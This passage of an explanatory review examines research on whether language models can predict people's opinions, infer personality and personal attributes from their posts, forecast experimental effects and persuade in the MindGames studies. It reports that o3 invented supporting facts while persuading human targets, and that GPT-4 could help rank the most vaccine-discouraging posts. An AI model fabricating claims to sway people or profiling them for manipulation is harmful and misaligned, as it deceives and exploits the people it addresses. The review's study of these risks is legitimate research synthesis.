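Campaigns often sort people into clusters with similar answers. Jia and colleagues then did this separately for the humans and the twins, and compared the two sets of clusters on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method, the score was between 0 and 0.011, and in the other it was 0.133. Clusters of real people can also be unstable, so the twins may not account for all of the disagreement. But a campaign that used twins to look for natural segments of an electorate would probably find segments that don't exist.

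Psychologists use a related test, called *measurement invariance*, to check whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two populations. Twins have passed it only in part. Their average personality profiles are close to people's, but how strongly each question is related to the trait it is supposed to measure differs.

The strongest predictor of whether a Dutch twin answered a question correctly was how much people's answers to it varied. Twins did best when most people gave the same answer, when there were few options, and when the person had common views. Knowing the individual is least useful for tailoring a message in these cases.

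### Why the scores differ so much

The table compares the same model in each study with and without the detailed personal data.

| Study and model | Detailed data per person | Questions predicted | What counts as accurate | Demographics only | All personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | Two-hour interview and survey answers | General Social Survey | Exact match | 60.4% | 72.8% |
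| Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Over 500 answers | 164 outcomes in new studies | Closeness | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Qwen 3 | Up to 728 further answers | 183 others from the same panel | Exact match or closeness, depending on the question | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Profile and relevant earlier answers | Regular Dutch panel surveys | Exact match | 50.7% | 53.1% |

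The percentages in different rows aren't comparable because they use different measures. If someone answered 5 on a seven-point scale, a prediction of 6 scores 0 for exact match and 0.83 for closeness. The gains from personal data are a bit more informative, though they also depend on the measure. They range from 0.2 points for the Columbia twins to 12.4 for Park's.

Much of that difference probably comes from how similar the predicted questions were to the ones the model had seen. When Park and colleagues included survey answers, they used the whole General Social Survey except the questions being asked. Kinzinger and Hartmann split one year's questions at random, so the test could include a question about someone's job while several others about the job stayed in the prompt. Jia and colleagues predicted one set of surveys from a different, earlier set. The Columbia participants faced entirely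 new material, just as a voter does when receiving a new leaflet.

The correlation of 0.590 is not a measure of how well models know people's opinions, because only seven of the 183 German test questions (about 4%) were about attitudes, values or personality. Most were about a person's circumstances, such as work, housing, migration and income, and these facts constrain each other. For example, someone who rents a small flat and is looking for work is unlikely to report a large income from investments.

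Correlations can also differ in kind. As Peng and colleagues point out, Park's original study calculated them across each participant's questions, not across people. One way to interpret a correlation across people is to pick two of them at random and ask how often the twins put them in the right order. If predictions and answers follow a joint normal distribution, the probability is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

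This gives about 56% for the Columbia twins, compared with 55% with demographics alone and 50% for a coin toss. It gives 70% for the best German result, compared with 60% with demographics.

A better model may not remove much of the shortfall. In an earlier version of their paper, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal data. It needed real answers from about 180 people on each outcome to match the twins, and even with 650 people its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the 500 questions captured little about the outcomes. There is a similar hint in the Park study, where replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, which is about two years newer, left the accuracy of interview-based twins at roughly 69%. The two versions scored slightly different sets of questions, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a large improvement would have been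 visible.

More data about a person doesn't always help either. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They suspect that once a model has the relevant information, further detail changes little. In the German panel, where each answer tends to add a separate fact, gains continued for longer but had mostly leveled off once the model had three quarters of the questions. An evaluator should therefore check whether the data bears on the question being asked, since a thousand supermarket receipts may help a lot in predicting someone's diet but very little in predicting their view of a tram line.

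### Inferring traits from a person's own words

Few people would give a two-hour interview to someone who wants to persuade them, but many have left years of writing online. Psychologists had already predicted personality from Facebook likes, using models trained for that task. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) tested whether general-purpose models could infer personality from social media posts without special training. Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Facebook status updates of 1,000 people and had the models estimate each person's Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

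The average correlation with people's own questionnaire scores was 0.29, similar to what specially trained models had achieved. By the formula above, a correlation of that size puts two people in the right order about 59% of the time. Both models tested are now old. The result mattered mainly because a persuader no longer needed thousands of labeled examples to make a rough guess at someone's personality.

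In Park's 2026 revision, Big Five traits that Claude Opus 5.5 inferred from interviews had a correlation of 0.83. This may be less of an advance than it seems, because it looks like another correlation within each person, which a model can raise just by knowing what most people are like. Predictions from demographics alone had a correlation of 0.73, even though their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the average scores.

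The errors are a better measure of what the interviews added. They fell to 0.57 with the interview and to 0.47 with the interview and survey answers together, compared with 0.30 when people took the same test twice. So a two-hour interview closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the error with no information about the individual and the error when people retook the test. Social media posts usually reveal less than such an interview, although there may be far more of them.

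The model also seems to rely more on what people say than on how they say it. When the researchers replaced each transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the person's own phrasing, the correlation fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Someone who wanted to hide their personality from such a model probably couldn't do it just by changing their tone.

Models are much better at inferring facts about people. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer attributes such as location, age, sex, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The clues could be indirect. For instance, someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions have to turn right from the left lane.

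This 85% is unrelated to Park's 85%. Staab and colleagues didn't know the users' true details, so they had people read the comments and label whatever they could work out, with the help of a search engine. The score measures agreement with careful human readers on attributes that had left some trace in the text. It may be too high for users who reveal little, and some labels may be wrong. The human readers are also the natural baseline, and the models' advantage over them was that they did the work about 100 times more cheaply and 240 times faster, by the researchers' estimate.

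The attributes in that study overlap heavily with the demographic facts that were enough, in the Columbia study, to match the accuracy of twins with over 500 answers. A persuader who can read someone's posts might therefore get much of what a demographic profile offers without asking any questions. The predictions would be somewhat less accurate than those in the Columbia study, because mistakes in inferring the person's attributes would carry over into the predictions of their opinions.

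## Testing predictions of choices and experimental results

A campaign needs to know what would change voters' minds as well as what they think now. Li and Ji found that a model's realistic survey answers are poor evidence that it can predict what would change people's minds, so researchers have to test those predictions directly. Models have done surprisingly well on these tests. In 2023, GPT-4 could rank the results of survey experiments about as well as groups of people could, and the models of 2026 also get the sizes of the effects roughly right. But almost all of this evidence concerns average effects.

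### Simulating an experiment

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 of these experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All of them used nationally representative US samples and were preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. *Nature* published the study in July 2026, but the main model it tested, GPT-4, has long been superseded.

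The economist Steve Bickley describes the method in a commentary. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, a message and a survey question from one of the experiments, and had it estimate how that person would answer. They did this for each condition of the experiment and compared the simulated answers. The example below applies the same procedure to two tram leaflets, with only three simulated residents and invented support scores from 0 to 100.

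| Simulated resident | No leaflet | Leaflet on journey times | Leaflet on clean air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired driver, 68 | 30 | 38 | 31 |
| Nurse without a car, 41 | 65 | 72 | 70 |
| Student, 20 | 70 | 76 | 79 |
| Average | 55 | 62 | 60 |

The predicted effect is 62 − 55 = 7 points for the leaflet on journey times and 60 − 55 = 5 points for the one on clean air.

Predictions made this way correlated strongly with the real effects. The team's 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. For studies that had not been published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90 in the working paper and stayed high in the *Nature* version, so memorization is unlikely to be the explanation. GPT-4 was about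 as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, and combining the two was more accurate than either alone.

GPT-4 was much less accurate at predicting the size of effects than at ranking them. Its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. If the same is true of the tram leaflets, the campaign should expect gains of about 3.5 and 2.5 points instead of 7 and 5. If printing is only worthwhile for a gain of at least three points, a campaign relying on the raw predictions would wrongly print the leaflet on clean air.

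The correlation of 0.85 also makes ranking messages look easier than it usually is for a campaign. The researchers calculated it across studies on many subjects, so part of it can come from telling studies with large effects from studies with small ones. A campaign typically compares several similar messages with the same aim. *Megastudies*, which test many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome, are closer to this. Across 15 megastudies with 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

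Even a mediocre ranking can be worth having. If predicted and true effects follow a joint normal distribution, then sending the message with the highest prediction, instead of one chosen at random, adds on average

r × σ × cₙ

where r is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, and cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten messages). Suppose the true effects of ten leaflets have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A correlation of 0.8 is then worth about 1.8 points, and a correlation of 0.4 about 0.9.

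Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined how someone might misuse this ability, and found that GPT-4 could help identify the social media posts that would most reduce people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages and still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing set. This is hard to prevent because a health agency deciding which rumors to answer first might ask for the same ranking.

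### Forecasting results that did not exist yet

A researcher can also ask the model directly what an experiment will find, without simulating participants. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested this, though only for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

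*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports a much broader test, run in November. The models had no web access and read researchers' published plans for studies whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. One question, for example, was how much a group of pricing treatments would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something.

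To compare errors across outcomes, Vivalt divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD). For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the SD is √[p(1 − p)]. If 10% of visitors normally buy something, the SD is 0.3, so an increase of three percentage points is an effect of 0.1 SD.

Vivalt tested GPT-6 Astra on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 SD, or about 1.6 percentage points in the shop example. On a 100-point opinion scale where people's answers have an SD of 25, that would be about 1.3 points. As a benchmark, Vivalt predicted each effect using the average effect in the other papers, which gave a median error of 0.082 SD. GPT-6 Astra's median error was about 35% smaller than the benchmark's, but its mean error was only about 20% smaller (0.098 against 0.122 SD) because a few papers with large misses strongly affect the mean.

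This benchmark is fairly weak because it ignores what each intervention was. A panel of experts answering the same questions would have been harder to beat. Vivalt tried a stronger approach on an older collection of development studies, predicting each result from other studies of the same intervention and outcome. Its median error was 0.093 SD, but the two sets of studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

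The forecasts were also close to the right size. When the real effects are plotted against the forecasts, a fitted line with a slope of 1 means that a forecast 0.10 SD higher goes with a real effect 0.10 SD higher, on average. The slope was 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. If forecasts were exactly twice the real effects, as GPT-4's roughly were, the slope would be 0.5.

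Newer models are probably better at judging the size of effects, but they were also given a different task. GPT-4 had to play respondents in short survey experiments, while Vivalt's models read whole research plans and forecast the effect directly. A forecaster who is unsure can move the estimate toward zero, but a simulated respondent has no natural way to do that and may also pay more attention to the message than a real person would. GPT-4 might have exaggerated less if the researchers had asked it for the effect directly, and GPT-6 Astra might exaggerate more if it had to play the respondents.

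The newer models were also fairly good at judging how uncertain their forecasts were. Vivalt asked six models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five models' ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for GPT-5.1, the oldest model. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a campaign could use the ranges to decide which messages to test on real people first.

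These results call for caution for two reasons. A model drafted 14,103 questions from the research plans, but most had no matching number in the published paper, and the main analysis used 1,459. The questions that survived Vivalt's screening may have been unusually easy. The models also tended to do better when the plan was longer, and a campaign testing a new leaflet may have no detailed plan to give them.

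Leakage is a smaller worry. The models did not report recalling any results from the papers in the test, but they did recall some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because their findings were already public.

### Mistakes that repeat

Vivalt's models could often identify which effects would be hard to predict, but an earlier test on field experiments found many consistent errors. Field experiments measure what people do in their ordinary lives, such as clicking on an advertisement or giving to charity. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. For each conclusion, one of OpenAI's GPT models had to choose between the true version, its reverse, and a claim of no relationship. For instance, it had to choose whether housing vouchers reduced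 employment, increased it, or made no difference.

The model was right 78% of the time. Random guessing among the three options would score 33%, but someone who knew that journals mostly report effects could ignore the "no effect" option and get close to 50%. Many of the papers were old enough to be in the model's training data.

Chen and colleagues asked the model each question several times. It was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%, so asking again and checking for agreement would miss most of its mistakes. The model had particular trouble with experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects of political persuasion.

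Models have also failed in a very simple game, the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, you should ask for 19 and collect 39. If you expect them to have thought of that, you should ask for 18, and so on. In the original experiment, people typically went three steps, to 17.

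In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the 11-20 money request game 1,000 times each. None reproduced the human distribution of choices. The most advanced models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, mostly asked for 20 or 19. Some models' answers changed when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English. Prompting techniques and examples of human play did not fix the mismatch. Only a version of GPT-4o trained on the human results matched them, and the researchers thought it was merely copying those results.

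The researchers suspected that memorization explained some of the models' earlier successes. The models could recite the instructions for more famous games that test the same kind of reasoning, but not for this game.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) later got better predictions from GPT-4o in the same game. They wrote prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning, found the mixture that best fitted the original players, and used it to predict play in four new versions. This reduced the prediction error by 53% to 73%, compared with GPT-4o without such prompts. Prompts based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes fitted one version but failed on others.

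Manning and Horton then generated 883,320 new games and had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500. In the average game, their simulated players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as plain GPT-4o did. (Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, and Horton advises Anthropic.) So the failure was partly due to how researchers had been prompting the model. But improving the predictions required human data from a similar game and a theory of what drives people's choices, and a campaign on a new subject may have neither.

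### Predicting choices without explaining them

Bickley warns that a model can predict people's responses without understanding them. He uses Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's phrase "illusions of understanding" for the way AI output can look insightful and lead people to think they understand more than they do. This problem matters more to a researcher who wants to know why a vaccination message works than to someone who only wants to pick the best of ten messages, as long as those messages resemble ones for which the model's forecasts have been accurate.

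The most detailed argument about prediction and understanding concerns Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. In these experiments, 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices in tasks such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.

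The researchers held back a tenth of the participants and had Centaur predict each of their choices from what that person had seen and done so far. They scored it by *negative log-likelihood*, −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which is equivalent to giving the person's choice a probability of about 64% each time. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56%), and the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56 (about 57%).

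Centaur also predicted people's choices well in experiments that differed from those in its training data. The training data included a game about spaceships, and Centaur still did better than Llama and a specialized model when the same game was about magic carpets. It also did better than both when a game had three slot machines instead of the usual two. It even predicted people's answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept that subject out of the training data.

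In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) accept that Centaur predicts behavior but deny that it is a model of cognition, because it doesn't specify a mechanism that produces the behavior. They argue that a theory of the mind should rule some behavior out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become more available as time passes, but they say Centaur could learn to predict data showing this pattern as readily as real data.

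Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, made a more practical objection. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and they swap after 50 rounds. A model that usually repeats the player's last choice will predict most rounds correctly, since people mostly stick with what works. Left to play by itself, it has no reason to switch when the machines swap. Centaur predicted the choices in this task well, but adapted only weakly when it had to play on its own, and in some runs it never switched at all. (A standard learning model took the place of human players in this test.)

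The two teams disagree about another task, in which people should explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more rounds. A persuader planning a whole conversation would face the same difficulty, because the model has to predict a reply, then the reply to its own next message, without real replies to correct it.

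Other critics had reported that much of Centaur's accuracy survived when they removed the task instructions or left only the record of earlier choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026), Oh and Gobet checked this by training smaller models on the same data and removing information from the prompts in 27 experiments. On their scale, 1 is the original performance and 0 is chance. Without the full instructions, the models still scored 0.84. When they also replaced what participants had seen and been told with vague phrases such as "a shape", the score fell to −0.12. With only the earlier choices left, it was −0.26.

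The models were therefore using the content of the experiments and not just continuing a sequence. Some of the collapse may have happened because the altered prompts looked unlike anything in training, but this probably doesn't explain all of it. Oh and Gobet still agree with the critics that such models explain nothing about how people arrive at a choice.

All 14 of their models beat Qwen3-14B, the best ordinary model they tested, on experiments of the kind used in training, but only three did on 18 new experiments. Most of what the extra training added was therefore specific to familiar tasks. This is close to what "shallow" meant at the start, although larger models generalized better to the new experiments.

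Centaur's data comes mostly from laboratory tasks. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on data closer to persuasion. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments. On studies not used in training, their best model's predictions were closer to the real distribution of answers than those of the original model, by 26% in the preprint and 36% in the conference version.

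Training a model on some conditions of a study improved its predictions for the other conditions by 71%. A campaign could similarly test a few leaflets on real people, train a model on their answers, and use it to screen many more leaflets. But the 71% refers to how well the model matches people's answers, so the campaign would still need to check the leaflets' predicted effects separately.

### From choosing a message to choosing its readers

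The high correlations are evidence only about the bottom row of the table, which gives each leaflet's average effect. They don't show whether the campaign in the tram example should send different leaflets to different kinds of people. Leaflet A, on journey times, works best on average, but the simulated student gains nine points from the leaflet on clean air and only six from leaflet A. The simulated retired driver gains one point from the clean air leaflet and eight from leaflet A.

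GPT-4 predicted effects generally well within different demographic groups, although it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This accuracy is of limited help for targeting, because if a message moves every group by about the same amount, a model that predicts the same effect for everyone will be accurate in every group.

Differences in how people respond seem harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An *interaction* means that the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a leaflet works better on students than on drivers. This is only indirect evidence, because many interactions in psychology are between two features of the experiment rather than between a message and a type of person. Digital twins don't obviously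 solve this problem, because they don't yet replicate the views of the individuals they represent, according to *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026).

More data of the same kind may not help. Oh and Gobet note that Centaur's training data doesn't follow the same person across experiments, and neither does a successor dataset 3.5 times the size. A model trained on either dataset can learn how people tend to behave in each task, but the data doesn't show how a person's response to one task relates to their response to another.

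## Testing whether a model can find out and use hidden beliefs

A persuader often needs to know something the listener hasn't mentioned, such as a worry about cost or a mistaken belief about what a policy does. Predictions from a profile can help, but asking is the surest way to find out. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, failed at this even though it could persuade people.

### Stories about false beliefs

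Researchers first tested theory of mind in language models with written stories like the one about Sally and her marble. Michal Kosinski used forty new stories, so that models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares to the performance of six-year-olds. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on a wider set of tests, including tests of false beliefs and misdirection.

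Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 how fragile such results could be. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she believed the label, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually end.

Models may still keep track of beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The experiment used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. The probes could separately identify what a character believed and what was true. The network therefore contained this information, although a probe can't show whether the model uses it.

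Newer models do much better on altered stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) tested several *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The test had 14 questions that applied Ullman's kinds of change to new material. Claude got full marks on ten questions and no marks on the other four. With its reasoning switched off, it averaged half marks.

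Almost every model failed the same four questions, and only GPT-5 got partial credit on two of them. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think that anyone who pictures the room will realize that Adu can see the flower as soon as he walks in. Claude's answer may be a new form of Ullman's problem, but it is partly due to the wording, since the answer is correct if Lin put the flower inside the suitcase.

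There is little left to measure on the standard task. People who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that a character who doesn't know this will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. In an experiment from *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave a probability of about 100% to the place where the character believed the object was. GPT-4o's answers varied widely.

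### Knowing the answer and acting on it

In these tests, the model reads a story that contains every fact it needs and answers a question someone else has chosen. A persuader, by contrast, has to notice what they don't know about the listener, ask about it, and work out what to say. Researchers call the ability these tests measure *literal* theory of mind, and the ability a persuader needs *functional* theory of mind.

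*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) compared the two directly in a team game. Players watch objects go in and out of containers, and then one of them has to name what is in a particular container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can give up half a point to tell another player something or ask them something, or it can pass and lose nothing. For example, if a teammate who is about to answer saw an apple go into the bag and left the room before someone swapped it for a ball, the model should tell them about the ball. If nobody touched the apple, it should pass and save the half point.

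Without written reasoning, a group of fairly capable models could say what the teammate falsely believed 99.7% of the time. But when they had to act, and the right choice depended on whether the teammate's belief was true or false, they chose correctly only 64% of the time (chance was 50%). They tended to tell the teammate the answer whether or not the teammate needed it. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, their score rose to 97%, so they had understood the rules. With reasoning switched on, the best models were nearly perfect.

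A high score on stories about Sally is therefore weak evidence that a model will use what it knows about a listener, at least if it has to reply without thinking first.

### How MindGames works

Moore and colleagues designed a game called MindGames to test planning theory of mind in a conversation. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, and then the target chooses one. A proposal can increase, decrease or not affect each of three things, which makes nine facts across the three proposals. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target will choose the persuader's favorite only after learning two of those four facts and not the other two.

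In the paper's example, the proposals affect the safety of language models, how fast they develop, and how much the public trusts them. The persuader wants proposal A. The target likes all three things, so each increase it knows about adds a point to a proposal's score and each decrease takes one away. If A starts at zero, the rules of the game fix the other scores:

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Target's choice |
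|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also, C makes models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also, B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to reveal the right two facts and nothing else, so it needs to know what the target likes and has already heard. Good news about A isn't enough, because the target keeps its earlier choice when there is a tie. If the persuader reveals everything, the target will choose B.

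In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see both of these on the screen. In the *hidden* condition, the persuader has to ask about them, so this condition is the real test of planning theory of mind.

To work out how often a persuader would succeed by luck, Moore and colleagues imagined one who picks facts at random, with repeats allowed. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two spoil the result and five make no difference. After n picks, the chance of having revealed both of the needed facts and neither of the harmful ones is

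P = (7ⁿ − 2·6ⁿ + 5ⁿ) / 9ⁿ

This is highest at six picks, where it is about 7.5%.

### Experiment 1: a target that only responds to facts

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, believed every fact it heard, and chose whichever proposal scored best. It never volunteered information, and charm had no effect on it. o3 played about 200 games in each condition. The human results came from 124 people who had played for an earlier paper.

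| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot (Experiment 1) | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values (Experiment 2) | o3 | 51% (43 games) | 66% (35 games) |
| | People | 34% (44 games) | 35% (62 games) |
| People with their own values (Experiment 3) | o3 | 43% (23 games) | 94% (18 games) |
| | People | 37% (57 games) | 54% (48 games) |

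o3 was about three times as successful as people when it could see what the bot knew and liked, but did no better than chance when it couldn't. People did about equally well in both conditions. Some never persuaded the bot, and a few succeeded every time.

o3 talked too much and asked too little. In the average hidden game, it revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions, while people revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. In one published conversation, o3 opened by praising proposal A for faster development and greater public trust. It asked how the bot felt about these only in its fourth message, and learned that the bot disliked both.

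The earlier paper offers some evidence on whether o3 was unable to use the answers or just didn't look for them. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that o1-preview, an older reasoning model, also did no better than chance in the hidden condition. They then tried variations on the game, running 20 games of each. o1-preview's success rate rose from 20% to 60% after it had seen an example of a successful game, and to 80% when the rules made it choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. But a hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't help.

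Twenty games is very few, and the variations helped other models less. DeepSeek-R1 improved only when it had to choose between asking and revealing. Models without reasoning asked more questions but succeeded no more often. Still, o1-preview seems to have had most of the ability it needed, but it lacked the habit of finding out what the target believed before revealing information. Moore and colleagues suggest a similar gap between ability and habit in o3, which was very good at working out what to reveal once it knew the target's mental state.

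They also caution that the failure could reflect trouble with planning several steps ahead, with memory, or with keeping track of who knows what, rather than a lack of understanding of minds. The bot was also an unusual partner because it never volunteered what it wanted, as people do in the conversations models learn from. However, people still succeeded with the same bot 29% of the time.

The bot's reliance on GPT-4o to recognize facts and questions in messages is another possible problem. When a person checked 74 messages, GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that revealed facts and 3 of the 17 that asked about the target's mind. Missed questions would have hurt o3 most in the hidden condition. But errors at that rate could hardly explain the drop from 65% to 6%, and the same classifier was used for human persuaders.

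### Experiments 2 and 3: people as targets

In the second experiment, people took the bot's place. Moore and colleagues told each of them what to like and dislike, and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. o3 succeeded in 51% of the hidden games, compared with 34% for human persuaders, although that difference could be due to chance. Its lead in the revealed condition, 66% against 35%, was statistically significant. In the hidden condition, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions per game.

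These figures leave out more than half of the 413 games. Players didn't finish 47, and in another 182, the target's first choice, made before any conversation, didn't match the values they were supposed to have. That left 184. The persuader can't have caused the mismatches, so excluding those games doesn't obviously favor either side. But the mismatches occurred in half of the completed games, which suggests that many targets hadn't understood their role or weren't trying very hard. When Moore and colleagues put those games back in, the overall pattern was much the same.

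The third experiment came closest to ordinary persuasion. The targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated with a short survey. One question was whether they would like language models to develop faster. A persuader could now win by changing what the target cared about, as well as what they knew. In the revealed condition, the persuader saw the target's survey answers.

o3 succeeded in 43% of the hidden games and 94% of the revealed ones, while human persuaders succeeded in 37% and 54%. The 94% is striking, but it means 17 games out of 18. The researchers kept only 146 of 422 games, again mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their estimated values. For o3, they kept 23 of the 83 completed hidden games and 18 of the 83 revealed ones.

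With the excluded games back in, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically clear in both conditions, but its benefit from seeing the survey answers no longer was. The jump from 43% to 94% is therefore weak evidence that personal data makes a model more persuasive.

### Can a model persuade without modeling a mind?

Moore and colleagues conclude that it can. With people, o3 succeeded by revealing a lot of information and asking few questions, much the same approach that had failed with the bot.

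One objection is that o3 may not have needed to ask, because a human target might say, unprompted, that they care most about the environment. That would make a hidden game more like a revealed one, where o3 was already strong. On this view, o3 did use a model of the target's mind, based on what the target volunteered.

To partly answer this, the researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the facts that came up in each conversation. In the second experiment's hidden condition, o3 persuaded the person in 51% of games, but its facts would have persuaded the bot in only 2%, the same percentage as for human persuaders. If o3 had picked up what people wanted and chosen its facts to match, those facts should have persuaded the bot far more often.

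So something other than well-chosen facts moved people, and part of it may have been politeness. When two proposals were equally good for the target, the bot kept its first choice, but a person could give way without losing anything. The targets in the second experiment don't seem to have been talked into bad decisions. By their assigned values, they never did worse than the bot would have done, and in 19% of games they did better.

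The published conversations also suggest a less innocent explanation, that o3 made up supporting details. In a game about ocean energy, it said that 2% of a project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. In one about school lunches, it cited studies in which children with too many choices threw more food away. The scenarios contain no such details and specify only whether a proposal would help or harm things like marine life or the school budget. The bot ignored such inventions, but a person had no easy way to check them, so a persuader willing to make things up would have less need to know what that person believed.

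Moore and colleagues also suggest that the amount of information helped. Their data gives this little support, because persuaders weren't noticeably more successful in games where they revealed more facts, after allowing for the persuader and the condition. However, they counted only facts about the proposals, which is a narrower measure than *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation.

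A more basic problem with the hidden games against people is that the researchers compared success with 7.5%, the rate at which random facts would persuade the bot. But a person who lost interest and picked one of the three proposals at random would choose the persuader's favorite a third of the time. The experiments also had no control group of people who reconsidered without talking to a persuader. Human persuaders' 34% and 37% are barely above a third, and o3's 43% comes from too few games (23) to be clearly above it. o3's 51% in the second experiment is more convincing, and its results in the revealed conditions are more convincing still.

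Persuading people is not good evidence of planning theory of mind, because o3 persuaded people without showing any sign of it. A model can probably persuade without it, too. Even the human persuaders mostly did without it when persuading people, whom they asked fewer than two questions per hidden game, compared with about six for the bot. The finding that language models can change minds doesn't depend on these few games, since much larger experiments with control groups have found the same.

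The experiments compare o3 with people, not with a version of o3 that asks better questions, so they don't rule out that planning theory of mind would help a persuader who had it. Moore and colleagues expect the skill to matter more with listeners who examine arguments carefully, because a stock pitch is less likely to persuade them, but they haven't tested this yet.

### Later models

The best of the models newer than o3 do well on related tests, but none of these tests requires everything the hidden condition did.

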